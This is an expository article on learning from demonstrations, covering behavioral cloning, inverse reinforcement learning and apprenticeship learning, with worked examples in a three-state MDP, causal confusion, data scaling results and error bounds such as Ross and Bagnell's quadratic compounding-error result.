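# Learning from demonstrations: recovering a teacher's policy or reward from its trajectories

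## What the learner is given and what it must recover

Learning from demonstrations is a family of methods in machine learning and robotics in which a system, the learner, acquires a skill from records of a teacher performing it. The teacher is usually a person but sometimes an existing control program. The approach is also called "imitation learning" or "apprenticeship learning", and many papers call the teacher the "expert" or "oracle". The records contain the situations the teacher met and what the teacher did in each, but not what the teacher was trying to achieve. Much of the subject's difficulty comes from this missing information.

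Demonstrations are useful when a task is easier to perform than to specify as a reward. Reinforcement learning can find good behavior by trial and error, but someone has to write the reward, a number that scores each step. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses highway driving as an example. A driver trades off following distance, distance from the curb and from pedestrians, a reasonable speed, perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, and a reluctance to change lanes too often. A reward for driving needs an exact weight for each of these, and Abbeel and Ng did not believe they could supply the weights, even though they could drive competently. They grant that the goal may be easy to state in English, for example as "personal happiness", but it is hard to write as a function of the states of the road. In practice, they report, engineers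 adjust the reward by hand until the behavior looks right. When teaching a young adult to drive, people find it far easier to demonstrate than to state a reward function.

Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) give two more reasons to learn from demonstrations in the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*. A robot can exploit a badly written reward in ways its designers never wanted, and trial and error can be costly or unsafe when people are nearby. They also note that reinforcement learning may work better if a good simulator makes trial and error easy, and that an inconsistent or unskilled teacher may pass on poor behavior. With demonstrations, the designer no longer has to write the reward but has to make assumptions about the teacher.

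### The task as a Markov decision process

Most of the theory describes the task as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, and transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a), often called the dynamics, which give the chance of each next state s′ after action a in state s. It also has a reward r(s, a) and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that a reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ as much as an immediate one. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

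The horizon is the number of steps in one run. It can be infinite, since discounting keeps the total reward finite, but a long finite horizon gives nearly the same total. Abbeel and Ng define their quantities over infinite runs and then cut the recordings off after log_γ(ε(1 − γ)) steps. This changes the discounted total by at most ε if the quantity being summed stays between 0 and 1 at each step. With a discount factor γ of 0.9 and a tolerance ε of 0.01, the cutoff is 66 steps.

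A world with three states is enough to make the definitions concrete. Its discount is 0.9, it has two actions, and nothing in it happens by chance:

| State | "Forward" leads to | "Side" leads to |
|---|---|---|
| start | goal | ditch |
| goal | goal | ditch |
| ditch | start | ditch |

Every run begins in the start state. Suppose for the moment that the reward is 1 for any action taken in the goal state and 0 for any action elsewhere.

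A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value in a state is the discounted reward it can expect to collect from there:

V_π(s) = E_π[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) | s₀ = s ]

The Q-function asks the same question about a single action, followed by the policy from then on:

Q_π(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) V_π(s′)

The policy that always goes forward collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 from goal. It reaches goal one step later from start, for a value of 9, and two steps later from the ditch, for a value of 8.1. In start, the Q-function is 9 for going forward and 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29 for stepping to the side once and then always going forward, so this mistake lowers the return by 1.71.

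No policy does better in this world, and there is a general test for that. The best achievable value, written V without a subscript, satisfies Bellman's equation:

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

The bracketed quantity is the optimal Q-function, Q(s, a), and an optimal policy picks an action that maximizes it in every state. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey that covers the machine-learning literature and a parallel one in economics, explains why the equation has exactly one solution. Applying the right-hand side to any two guesses at V leaves them at most γ times as far apart as before, so repeated application makes every guess converge to the same function.

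One more quantity does a great deal of work in this field. The occupancy measure of a policy records how often the policy visits each state-action pair, in expectation and with later visits discounted:

d_π(s, a) = E_π[ Σₜ γᵗ 1(sₜ = s, aₜ = a) ]

Here 1(…) equals 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. For the always-forward policy, the pair (start, forward) has occupancy 1, the pair (goal, forward) has 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9, and every other pair has 0. The total is 10 because the occupancies of any policy sum to 1/(1 − γ).

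The value of a policy is then a weighted sum, Σ d_π(s, a) r(s, a) over all pairs. In the example this gives 9 × 1 = 9, the value already found for start. The policy affects this sum only through d_π, which does not depend on r, so two policies with the same occupancy measure earn the same total under every reward. A learner that matched the teacher's occupancies would therefore do as well as the teacher, even if it never recovered the teacher's reward.

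### Trajectories in place of a reward

The learner is given an MDP without its reward, which Abbeel and Ng write as MDP\R. Instead of the reward, it receives trajectories, each a recorded run of states and actions, (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …). In their lecture notes *Imitation learning*, Liu and Wang list what the learner has in a typical version of the problem: the state space, the action space, one or more of the teacher's trajectories, and some way to sample what happens after an action. In this version it has no explicit table of transition probabilities. Other authors give the learner more information about the transitions, and some give it only the trajectories.

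The probability of a trajectory is a product with two kinds of factor:

p(s₀) × Πₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

The teacher contributes the terms in π, and the environment contributes the rest. The learner sees only the teacher's actions, not the terms in π themselves. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, avoid the word "teacher" for this reason. In knowledge distillation, where one neural network trains another, the "teacher" network provides its full set of probabilities. At a crossroads, it might assign 80 percent to a right turn, whereas a demonstration would show only that the teacher turned right.

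In the three-state world, the teacher always goes forward, so every recording runs start, forward, goal, forward, goal, and so on. The ditch never appears in them, and more recordings would be identical to the first.

Surveys often divide methods for learning from such data into two groups. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, a monograph by Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, separates methods that replicate the behavior directly from methods that learn its hidden objective. Liu and Wang divide the second group again, which gives three questions. Their division is better because a method can succeed at one question and fail at another.

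Behavioral cloning tries to copy the teacher's policy through supervised learning, with each recorded state as an input and the action the teacher took there as the correct output.

In inverse reinforcement learning (inverse RL), the learner infers the teacher's reward. Gammelli and colleagues compare this with cloning the teacher's policy, using the example of a robot that has to cross a city quickly. A cloned policy may learn to turn right at a particular intersection, but this doesn't help at an intersection the teacher never visited. An inferred reward may capture a preference for roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, which applies on any street. Inverse RL also works at scale. Rawat and Rust describe a route-preference model for Google Maps with 360 million parameters, fitted to 110 million trips, that improved global route quality by 16 to 24 percent. They know of no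 larger published application.

In the narrow sense, "apprenticeship learning" means using an inferred reward to get a good policy, although Abbeel and Ng apply the term to all learning from a teacher. Their algorithm shows that getting a good policy is a separate problem from recovering the reward. It estimates rewards along the way and ends with a policy that performs nearly as well as the teacher's under the teacher's true reward, yet it may never find that reward. The algorithm matches feature expectations, which are the expected discounted sums of chosen features of the states, such as whether a car is in the middle lane. Feature expectations are a coarser summary of behavior than the occupancy measure, but matching them is enough to match the teacher's performance if the reward is a weighted sum of the features.

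| Goal | What the learner takes in | What it returns | What it needs to know about transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the policy (behavioral cloning) | State-action pairs and a class of candidate policies | A policy | Nothing, for the fitting itself |
| Infer the reward (inverse RL) | Trajectories or the teacher's whole policy, a class of candidate rewards, and an assumption about how the teacher chooses | A reward, or a set of rewards that fit equally well | A transition model in the classic methods; recorded or sampled transitions in model-free ones |
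| Get a good policy by way of a reward (apprenticeship learning) | Trajectories and a set of features from which to build rewards | A policy that performs about as well as the teacher's | A model or simulator good enough to find the best policy for each trial reward |

The last column differs from row to row because a learner can copy an action without knowing what it does, but to explain the action by a reward, it has to compare the action with the alternatives. How good an alternative is depends mostly on where it leads. The recordings from the three-state world show that forward leads to goal but never show where side leads, so the learner cannot tell from them what the teacher was turning down.

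### Two models of how the teacher chooses

Inferring a reward from behavior requires an assumption about how the two are connected, called a behavioral model. Liu and Wang point out that without one, any reward could underlie the observed trajectories. Two behavioral models dominate the literature.

The strictly optimal teacher only ever takes a best action:

π(a | s) > 0 only if Q(s, a) = max over a′ of Q(s, a′)

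This model is simple, but it can't account for a teacher who takes different actions in the same state, which is common in real recordings. Rawat and Rust observe that, barring ties, each state has a single best action. Without ties, the model therefore gives such recordings a probability of zero.

The Boltzmann-rational teacher favors better actions without always taking the best one:

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/σ) / Σ_a′ exp(Q(s, a′)/σ)

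σ sets the amount of noise. As it falls toward zero, the teacher becomes optimal, breaking ties evenly, and as it grows, the choice among actions becomes uniformly random. In the three-state world, the gap between forward and side in start is 1.71, so a teacher with σ = 1 goes forward about 85 percent of the time, one with σ = 0.25 about 99.9 percent, and one with σ = 10 only about 54 percent. The formula also makes mistakes more common where the gap is smaller. In the ditch the gap is only 0.81, and the teacher with σ = 1 goes forward 69 percent of the time.

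These numbers give the learner some evidence about σ. A teacher with σ = 1 would complete ten actions without a sidestep in about 19 percent of runs, so many long recordings without a sidestep count heavily against that value. But the formula depends only on the ratio Q/σ, so doubling both σ and every reward leaves the teacher's behavior unchanged. The learner therefore cannot tell a careful teacher with mild preferences from a sloppy teacher with strong ones by behavior alone.

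There is a wrinkle about which Q belongs in the formula. The figures above use the Q-function from Bellman's equation, which assumes perfect choices from the next step onward. By Rawat and Rust's account, an early Bayesian method for inverse RL did the same, and so treated the teacher's randomness as error. Most later work uses a "soft" Q-function that builds the randomness into the future as well, with a smoothed maximum in place of the true one:

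Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) σ log Σ_a′ exp(Q(s′, a′)/σ)

The soft version has two readings. In the first, the teacher places some value on acting unpredictably. In the second, which economists prefer, the teacher always chooses perfectly but responds to small private considerations that the records omit. If these considerations follow the bell-like Gumbel distribution, both readings give the same choice probabilities. On the economists' reading, a Boltzmann teacher makes no mistakes and only looks noisy because the observer can't see everything that affects its choices.

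Behavioral cloning requires no assumption about how well the teacher acts. Rawat and Rust note that enough state-action pairs will reveal a decision rule whether or not the actions were any good, so cloning reproduces bad habits as faithfully as good ones. Inverse RL needs a model of the teacher's behavior, and a wrong model can yield a wrong reward. Abbeel and Ng's method falls between the two. It assumes that the teacher is trying, "without necessarily succeeding", to maximize a weighted sum of known features, and it guarantees performance close to the teacher's own. The guarantee still holds when the teacher is mediocre, but it is less valuable.

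### Where the problem came from

Engineers posed the inverse question decades before machine learning took it up. In *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, Kalman (1964) started from a control law (control theory's term for a policy) and asked for all the performance indices under which it is optimal. His complete analysis covers only linear systems that do not change over time, with quadratic losses and a single control variable. This problem is called inverse optimal control, though the term's meaning has since varied. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses it for recovering the map from states to actions, while Gammelli and colleagues treat it as a synonym for inverse RL. The second usage is closer to Kalman's statement of the problem.

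Economists came to the question separately. Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, studied how Harold Zurcher, superintendent of maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, decided when to replace engines. The paper's lasting contribution was the nested fixed point algorithm. An outer loop searches for the parameters of the hidden reward that make the observed choices most likely, and an inner loop solves the decision problem for each set of parameters tried. The choice probabilities in that model follow the Boltzmann formula with the soft Q-function. Economists wanted the reward to predict behavior under conditions nobody had yet observed. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which had taxed new cars heavily for so long that past data held little evidence of what a lower tax would do. A model of what car owners want could be used to estimate the effect.

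Direct copying developed separately in robotics. Pomerleau (1988), in *ALVINN*, described a small neural network that turned images from a camera and a laser range finder into a steering direction. This first version learned from simulated road images. A later system is a clearer case of learning from a teacher. In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau reported that it could learn to control a modified Chevy van in under five minutes by watching a human drive.

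*Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (Russell, 1998), a three-page conference abstract, introduced inverse RL as a named problem. According to an introduction on the forum LessWrong, Russell's motives included that nobody can directly observe the rewards of humans and animals, and that inferring a demonstrator's reward could be a useful step toward learning the demonstrator's task. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites Russell in support of the view that a reward carries over to new agents and settings better than a policy does.

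Ng and Russell supplied the first algorithms two years later, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Two of the three assume that the learner knows the teacher's entire policy. The third needs only a finite set of trajectories, which the paper calls the more realistic case. In all three cases, a large set of rewards makes the same behavior optimal, a difficulty already implicit in Kalman's request for *all* the performance indices. The set includes the reward that is zero everywhere, since it makes every policy equally good.

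## What recorded trajectories contain and what they leave out

The methods in this field convert recordings into three forms of data that a learner can use. The examples below use the first five steps of a recording from the three-state world. In those steps, the teacher goes forward once from start and then four times from goal.

Behavioral cloning turns the recording into one labeled state-action pair per step, with (start, forward) appearing once and (goal, forward) four times. This drops the order of the steps and the state that followed each action. To estimate the transitions, a learner has to keep triples (s, a, s′) instead, a format that Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis list alongside plain pairs.

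The empirical occupancy measure averages over n recordings how often each pair occurs, with later visits discounted:

d̂(s, a) = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₜ γᵗ 1(sₜ = s and aₜ = a in recording i)

With a discount of 0.9, the five steps give 1 for (start, forward) and 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.6561 ≈ 3.1 for (goal, forward). The true value for the second pair is 9, so five steps are far too few to estimate it.

An estimate of feature expectations sums features of the states in the same way, where φ(s) is the list of feature values in state s:

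μ̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ in recording i)

If the features are "in goal" and "in ditch", a long recording gives estimates of about 9 and 0. How informative these estimates are depends on the features. If the only feature were "in start", the teacher would score 1 because it visits start once, but so would a policy that immediately steps into the ditch and stays there. A method that compares policies by their feature expectations, as apprenticeship learning does, would not distinguish them.

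### How much a recording is worth

A recording of 1,000 steps yields 1,000 labeled examples, but these usually contain less information than 1,000 examples from separate runs, because each state in a run depends on the one before. Separate runs are independent samples if each starts afresh and the teacher follows the same policy throughout.

Suppose one drive in a hundred takes place in snow, and the snow lasts for the whole drive. Ten drives of 1,000 steps each give 10,000 examples, but the chance that any of them shows snow is only 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10 percent. If the 10,000 steps were drawn independently, about 100 would show snow.

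A standard formula from statistics puts a number on the loss. If any two steps of the same run have correlation ρ in the quantity to be averaged, then n runs of H steps are worth

nH / (1 + (H − 1)ρ)

independent steps. For ten runs of 1,000 steps, a correlation of 0.1 leaves an effective sample of about 99, and a correlation of 1 leaves 10, the number of runs. In practice the correlation usually fades as steps get further apart, so a long run through many situations is worth more than a long run that stays in one.

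The same thing happens in the theory of behavioral cloning. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) considers a learner that picks from a finite class Π of candidate policies that includes the teacher's. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of steps on which the learner disagrees with the teacher, measured along the teacher's own runs, is at most of order log(|Π|/δ)/n, where n is the number of recordings. The bound does not depend on their length. Because the steps within a recording can depend on one another, longer recordings cannot be guaranteed to help in general, even when the class has only two policies.

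### What is missing

Most obviously, recorded trajectories leave out the reward. A teacher that earns 1 for each step at the goal always goes forward, but so does a teacher that loses 1 for each step in the ditch and gains nothing elsewhere, so their recordings are identical. They would behave differently in a world that also had a safe resting place, because only the first teacher would have a reason to leave it for the goal.

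The recordings also omit the outcomes of actions the teacher didn't take, such as stepping to the side in start. If stepping to the side led to goal rather than the ditch, it would carry no penalty, and the teacher might go forward only out of habit. The recordings would look the same either way, so the learner can't tell whether the choice mattered.

Finally, the recordings don't show what the teacher would do in states it avoids. A policy that goes forward everywhere matches the recordings, and so does one that goes forward in start and goal but to the side in the ditch. Both earn 9 from start, but from the ditch the first earns 8.1 and the second earns nothing. A skilled teacher's recordings leave out more of these states, because it makes few mistakes and so rarely shows how to recover from one. Some researchers add noise to the teacher's actions while recording so that the recordings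 include such states.

Researchers call the range of situations in the data its coverage. Large collections more often have few examples of a situation than none. Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA assembled more than 8,000 hours of driving from over ten countries for *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. Lane keeping made up 91.8 percent of the data, turns 5.2 percent and lane changes 3 percent. At that rate, their smallest training set, 16 hours, would contain less than half an hour of lane changes.

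### Misleading cues

A recorded state contains only what the recording equipment captured, and the teacher may have seen more. Osa and colleagues classify methods partly by whether the learner has access to the teacher's full state. A learner without that access may still predict the teacher's actions well by relying on something that correlates with them but doesn't cause them.

Often this cue is the teacher's previous action. In the three-state world, "go forward" and "repeat your last action, starting with forward" both fit every recording. After one accidental step into the ditch, a learner with the first rule climbs out, while a learner with the second stays there permanently. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem. The previous action predicts the next one well because actions come in long stretches. If a driver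 brakes once in 200 video frames, for 20 frames, then a policy that repeats the last action is right on 99 percent of them and wrong only on the two where the driver started or stopped braking.

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, gave the problem its best-known illustration. Two identical networks learn to drive from the same recordings, but only one of them can see the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. That network learns to brake when the light is on. It predicts the recorded actions well and drives badly.

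The example is imaginary, but their experiments reproduced its structure in five standard control tasks: driving a weak car up a hill (MountainCar), making a simulated one-legged robot hop (Hopper), and playing the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. They trained the teachers by reinforcement learning, then trained two learners on the same demonstrations. One learner's input included the teacher's previous action, either as an extra number or as a symbol on the game screen. The other learner got random noise in place of the number, or a screen without the symbol.

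Both learners predicted held-out demonstrations with almost no error. When they acted on their own, the learner without the cue approached the teacher's score as the number of demonstrations grew. The learner with the cue needed many more demonstrations to do so, or never did. In Pong, it played worse despite having the lower prediction error.

De Haan and colleagues also reprint Wang and colleagues' results from a driving experiment in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A policy that received the car's past path predicted held-out driving better than one that did not, but it drove little more than half as far and averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4 for the other policy. The collision figures vary widely (±5.7 and ±2.6), so this is weaker evidence than the five controlled tasks.

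In MountainCar, the learner could not find the misleading cue by studying the recordings more closely. The previous action shared 0.65 bits of information with the teacher's next action, while one of the two inputs that the teacher used shared only 0.38. Statistical methods for finding causes usually test what each input adds once the past is known, but on that test each of the three inputs added less than 0.03 bits. De Haan and colleagues solved the problem by experiment. They trained one network that could act on any subset of its inputs, ran it with different subsets, and favored those that earned the most reward. This took tens of runs in MountainCar and Hopper, and it required a score for each run, which the recordings lack. A variant that asked the teacher for new answers instead was ineffective in the Atari games.

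The problem still affects research on driving. Naumann and colleagues withheld the car's past path from their model. *WOD-E2E* (2025), which introduces a Waymo driving dataset, notes that on the older nuScenes dataset a program can score well by extrapolating the car's past motion, without using the camera images.

Yet dropping the past altogether has a cost, because it can reveal what the teacher knew. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, separate two kinds of hidden variable, or "confounder", with the example of airline tickets. The people who set profit margins know about seasons and events that the dataset omits. Fluctuating operating costs also move the final price, and neither the people nor the learner can see these at the time. The recorded action is then

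aₜ = π_T(sₜ, uₜ) + εₜ

where π_T is the teacher's policy, uₜ is what only the teacher sees and εₜ is the noise hidden from both. A learner can partly infer the season from the history hₜ of earlier states and prices. The best it can do is π_h(hₜ), the teacher's average choice given that history. But cloning fits something else:

E[aₜ | hₜ] = π_h(hₜ) + E[εₜ | hₜ]

The last term biases the result. If high costs last several days, they raise both the earlier prices in the history and today's price, and the learner wrongly attributes their effect to the teacher's intention.

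If the noise at one time is independent of the noise k steps earlier, there is a way out. Averaged over everything that could follow a history that stops k steps ago, the noise comes to zero, which leaves

E[aₜ − π_h(hₜ) | hₜ₋ₖ] = 0

The learner can estimate π_h from this condition using only the recordings, but it must know k or an upper bound on k, and the noise must be additive in the action. The method also weakens as k grows, because older history predicts the present less well.

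Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, instead remove the misleading input. In their main example, the teacher steers a simulated four-legged robot through a maze and can see which way the robot faces. For direction, the learner has only a compass, which a hidden wind disturbs. It may learn to turn right when the compass points east, and then walk into walls when the wind changes. Tagor and colleagues use a diagram of which variables influence which to identify safe inputs, such as position and joint angles, and discard the compass.

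The experiments tested four imitation algorithms, each with and without this correction, after the wind was changed. In the medium maze, the teacher reached the goal in 88 percent of runs, the corrected learners in 74 to 91 percent, and the uncorrected learners in none. In the large maze, the teacher succeeded in 56 percent of runs, the corrected learners in 7 to 59 percent, and the uncorrected learners again in none. The results for a simulated humanoid are less clear. In its largest maze, the teacher succeeded in only 7 percent of runs, and the difference between plain cloning (5 percent) and corrected cloning (8 percent) is within the margin of error.

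The corrected and uncorrected versions performed about equally well while the wind stayed as it was in the demonstrations, so a developer who tested only under those conditions would have had no warning. The correction requires someone to supply the diagram, which is hard to do for a camera image of a busy street.

### Recordings without actions

Some recordings contain states but no actions. A video of a person folding a shirt shows where the hands and the cloth went, but not the commands that would make a robot do the same. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis call learning from such data "implicit imitation".

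One approach fills in the missing actions with an inverse dynamics model, which predicts an action from the states before and after it. The learner first acts on its own and trains the model on the triples (s, a, s′) it records. It then uses the model to label each step of the teacher's recording with the most likely action, and trains a policy on the labeled recording by behavioral cloning.

In the three-state world this works perfectly, because the two actions never lead from a state to the same place. A move from start to goal must have been "forward". In general, the model learns

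p(a | s, s′) = p(s′ | s, a) π(a | s) / Σ_a′ p(s′ | s, a′) π(a′ | s)

where π is the policy that produced the triples. If two actions have the same visible effect, the transitions can't separate them and the model falls back on π. But π describes how the learner explored, not what the teacher prefers. The mistake is harmless if the actions really are interchangeable. It matters if they differ in something the video doesn't show, such as how hard a hand grips.

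According to Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, methods that avoid modeling the dynamics have become more common in recent years, and inverse dynamics models less dominant. Some robotics work still uses inverse dynamics, though. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026), a recipe for training robots partly on first-person human video, includes a version in which the network predicts actions from future frames as well as the current one.

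Even a correct label is of limited use if the learner's body differs from the teacher's. A robot with a two-finger gripper cannot copy a five-finger grasp, and it may be unable to make a motion that is easy for a human arm. The effects on the objects carry over best. Developers therefore tend to train first on human video and then add recordings from the robot itself.

In *HumanNet* (2026), a model that started from 1,000 hours of first-person video did about as well as one that started from 100 hours of robot recordings, and slightly better on several groups of tasks. The comparison used prediction loss on held-out data, which may be a poor guide to how a robot performs. In *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation*, Allshire, Singh and colleagues (2026) found no significant correlation between that kind of loss and real-world success in their own robot policies.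 The distance between predicted and recorded actions, a more direct measure, did track success.

### Collecting demonstrations, and how many it takes

Teleoperation is the usual way to avoid a mismatch between the teacher's body and the robot's. A person steers the robot itself while it records its observations and actions. *Single-Controller Teleoperation and Multimodal Dataset Generation for a Mobile Manipulator* (2026) states that teleoperation is slow and expensive, that an awkward interface lowers the quality of the data, and that the operator of a robot with wheels and an arm has to control both at once.

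Allshire and colleagues released the largest open collection of this kind in June 2026. Their ABC-130K dataset has 134,806 recordings of a two-armed robot doing 195 tasks, such as folding boxes and taking credit cards out of wallets. The recordings total 3,553 hours and average about a minute and a half each.

Recording people directly is cheaper. In the first stage of training its GEN-1 model, the robotics company Generalist used more than half a million hours of data from devices worn by people and no robot data. Generalist reports that about one hour of robot data per task then brought average success to 99 percent on a set of tasks such as packing phones and folding boxes. Models without the first stage averaged 19 percent. The comparison doesn't isolate the value of the demonstrations, because GEN-1 also used reinforcement learning and a newer design.

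For vehicles, demonstrations can be collected as a by-product of driving. The car carries the sensors, and the human drives the same vehicle that the learner will control. According to *CROWD* (2026), a survey and dataset of dashcam footage, NVIDIA's PhysicalAI-AV dataset has 1,727 hours from 25 countries, in 20-second clips.

*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) separates the effect of the number of demonstrations from the effect of their variety. People used hand-held grippers to demonstrate two tasks, pouring water and placing a computer mouse on its pad, in 32 environments with a different object in each. The researchers trained policies on subsets of these recordings and scored them in eight new environments with new objects. The shortfall from a perfect score fell roughly as a power law in the number of environment-object pairs.

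More recordings of the same pairs soon stopped helping. With 8, 16 and 32 pairs, performance leveled off at about 400, 800 and 1,600 recordings, or about 50 per pair. The reason is much the same as for steps within a run: recordings made in one kitchen all share that kitchen. Four people then spent an afternoon collecting 50 recordings for each of 32 pairs on two new tasks, folding towels and unplugging chargers. The resulting policies succeeded about 90 percent of the time in new places.

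The plateau probably doesn't apply to every kind of difficulty. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) studied peg insertion and two other tasks where accuracy is the main obstacle. The failure rate on these tasks fell as a power law in the number of demonstrations, and stricter precision required more demonstrations.

More human video also brings steady gains, but each gain takes more hours of video than the last. In the *Open-HumanWAM* experiments, success on a benchmark of robot tasks was 69.5 percent with no human video, 71.2 percent with 100 hours and 80.0 percent with 10,000 hours. The fitted curve is linear in the logarithm of the hours. *EgoScale* (2026) found the same shape for prediction loss between 1,000 and 20,000 hours and reports "no evidence of diminishing returns", but that is true only on the logarithmic scale. Between 100 and 10,000 hours, each tenfold increase added about 4.4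 percentage points of success, so at the same rate the next 4.4 points would take another 90,000 hours.

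## Recovering the policy directly by behavioral cloning

Behavioral cloning has three steps:

1. Choose a policy class Π, the set of policies the learner can end up with. This might be every table of action probabilities, or every setting of the weights in a neural network.
2. Find the policy in Π that makes the recorded actions most probable, by minimizing L(π) = Σᵢ Σₜ −log π(aₜ | sₜ) over all steps t of all recordings i.
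3. Deploy that policy, which from then on picks an action in every state it reaches, without the teacher's help.

L(π) is the log loss. A recorded action adds 0.01 to the loss if the policy gave it a probability of 0.99, and 4.6 if the policy gave it 0.01. Suppose the learner keeps a separate probability for each state of the three-state world, and a noisy teacher went forward in 17 of 20 recorded visits to start. If p is the learner's probability of going forward from start, the loss from that state is −17 log p − 3 log(1 − p), which is smallest at p = 0.85, the recorded frequency.

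The always-forward teacher's demonstrations never include the ditch, so a cloned policy's behavior there comes from its initial weights or from what it learned in similar-looking states. Language models learn to predict text with the same loss, where the state is the text so far and the action is the next word or word fragment.

### ALVINN and the missing recoveries

Pomerleau's first ALVINN network had 1,217 inputs, 29 hidden units, and 45 output units for steering directions, from sharp left to sharp right. Of the inputs, 960 carried a 30-by-32-pixel camera image, 256 carried the range finder's readings, and one indicated whether the road had been lighter or darker than its surroundings in the previous image. After 40 passes through 1,200 simulated images, the network came within two units of the correct direction about 90 percent of the time on new simulated images. It then drove a van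 along a 400-meter path through the woods at half a meter per second.

Pomerleau saw a problem with training the network on a human's driving. The network would need examples of how to return to the center of the road after a mistake, but a good driver stays in the center and so provides few of them.

The later version, which did learn from a human, generated these examples in software. From each camera image, it made 14 more, showing the road as it would look if the van were up to 1.75 meters to the left or right, in steps of 0.25 meters. It moved nearby pixels further than distant ones to keep the perspective correct. Pomerleau also adjusted the driver's steering direction for each shifted image to account for the van's new position, so each image of a centered van yielded 14 examples of recovery.

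Training on only straight road for a while also made the network lose the ability to take curves, so Pomerleau kept a buffer of 200 images. Each new batch of 15 replaced the ten with the lowest prediction error and five chosen at random. The random replacements kept the buffer from filling with the driver's momentary steering errors, which the network could never learn to predict. After about 50 rounds, the network could steer at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed, including on stretches of road it had not been trained on.

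The shifted images worked because Pomerleau knew, independently of the recordings, how the view changes when a van moves sideways and which way to steer in response. The method also covers only one kind of mistake, and a designer would need other knowledge to create examples of recovering from a skid or a wrong turn.

### How small errors can grow with the square of the horizon

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much the missing recoveries can cost. Suppose each step of a task costs between 0 and 1, and a run has T steps. Let ε be the share of steps on which the learner disagrees with the teacher, measured in the states that the teacher visits. Then

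learner's expected cost ≤ teacher's expected cost + εT²

The argument is short if the teacher is deterministic, meaning that it always takes the same action in the same state. Until its first mistake, the learner visits the same states as the teacher would. The chance that the first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most εₜ, the learner's error rate at that step of the teacher's runs. After the mistake the learner could be anywhere, and each of the T − t + 1 steps from t onward can cost up to 1 more than the teacher's. The total extra cost is at most

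Σₜ εₜ (T − t + 1) ≤ T Σₜ εₜ = T × εT = εT²

One factor of T counts the opportunities to make a mistake, and the other counts the steps that a mistake can spoil.

In the three-state world, let each step in the ditch cost 1 and each run last 100 steps. The teacher never enters the ditch. The learner steps to the side by accident on 1 percent of its steps in start and goal. If it never leaves the ditch, the chance that it is there at step t is 1 − 0.99ᵗ⁻¹, and the expected number of steps in the ditch is

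100 − (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰)/0.01 ≈ 37

If it climbs out at once, it loses one step per slip, and the expected number is about 1. The recordings are not enough to distinguish these two learners.

The quadratic growth is clearest in short runs. A learner that never leaves the ditch once it falls in spends an average of 0.44 steps there in a run of 10 steps and 1.8 in a run of 20, about four times as many. In longer runs the growth slows because the learner is usually in the ditch already.

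The bound allows a cost of 100 in this example, well above 37, but another learner nearly reaches it. Suppose the learner always steps to the side in start, never makes a mistake in goal, and never leaves the ditch. The teacher spends only one of its 100 steps in start, so this learner's error rate is also 1 percent, but the learner spends 99 steps in the ditch. The average error rate does not show whether the mistakes happen in the states where they do the most damage. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a similar example showing that no better bound holds in general.

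They also prove a better bound using ε, the learner's error rate in the states it visits itself. The extra cost is at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over afterward. In the three-state world u is 1, because the teacher would climb straight out. A learner that also climbs out has an error rate of about 1 percent in its own states, which gives a bound of 1. A learner that stays in the ditch is wrong on every step there, so its error rate is about 37 percent and the bound is 37. To measure this rate, someone has to ask the teacher what it would do in the states the learner reaches.

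### Why the horizon can drop out

Ross and Bagnell's bound takes the error rate as given. Foster and colleagues asked instead how small n recordings make it, and what follows for regret, the teacher's expected total reward minus the learner's. Let R be the largest total reward that a run can earn. If the teacher is deterministic and its policy is in Π, behavioral cloning with log loss satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

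regret ≤ 8R log(2|Π|/δ)/n

The horizon T does not appear explicitly in the bound, but R, the maximum total reward of a run, can depend on it. If a run earns 1 for success and 0 for failure, R is 1 regardless of the run's length. If every step can earn up to 1, R equals T, and the bound grows linearly with the horizon instead of quadratically.

The older analysis combined two bounds. The error rate is at most of order log|Π|/n, and an error rate of ε can lower the expected return by up to order RTε. Combining them gives RT log|Π|/n, which has an extra factor of T. Each bound is the best possible on its own, but the two bounds describe different learners.

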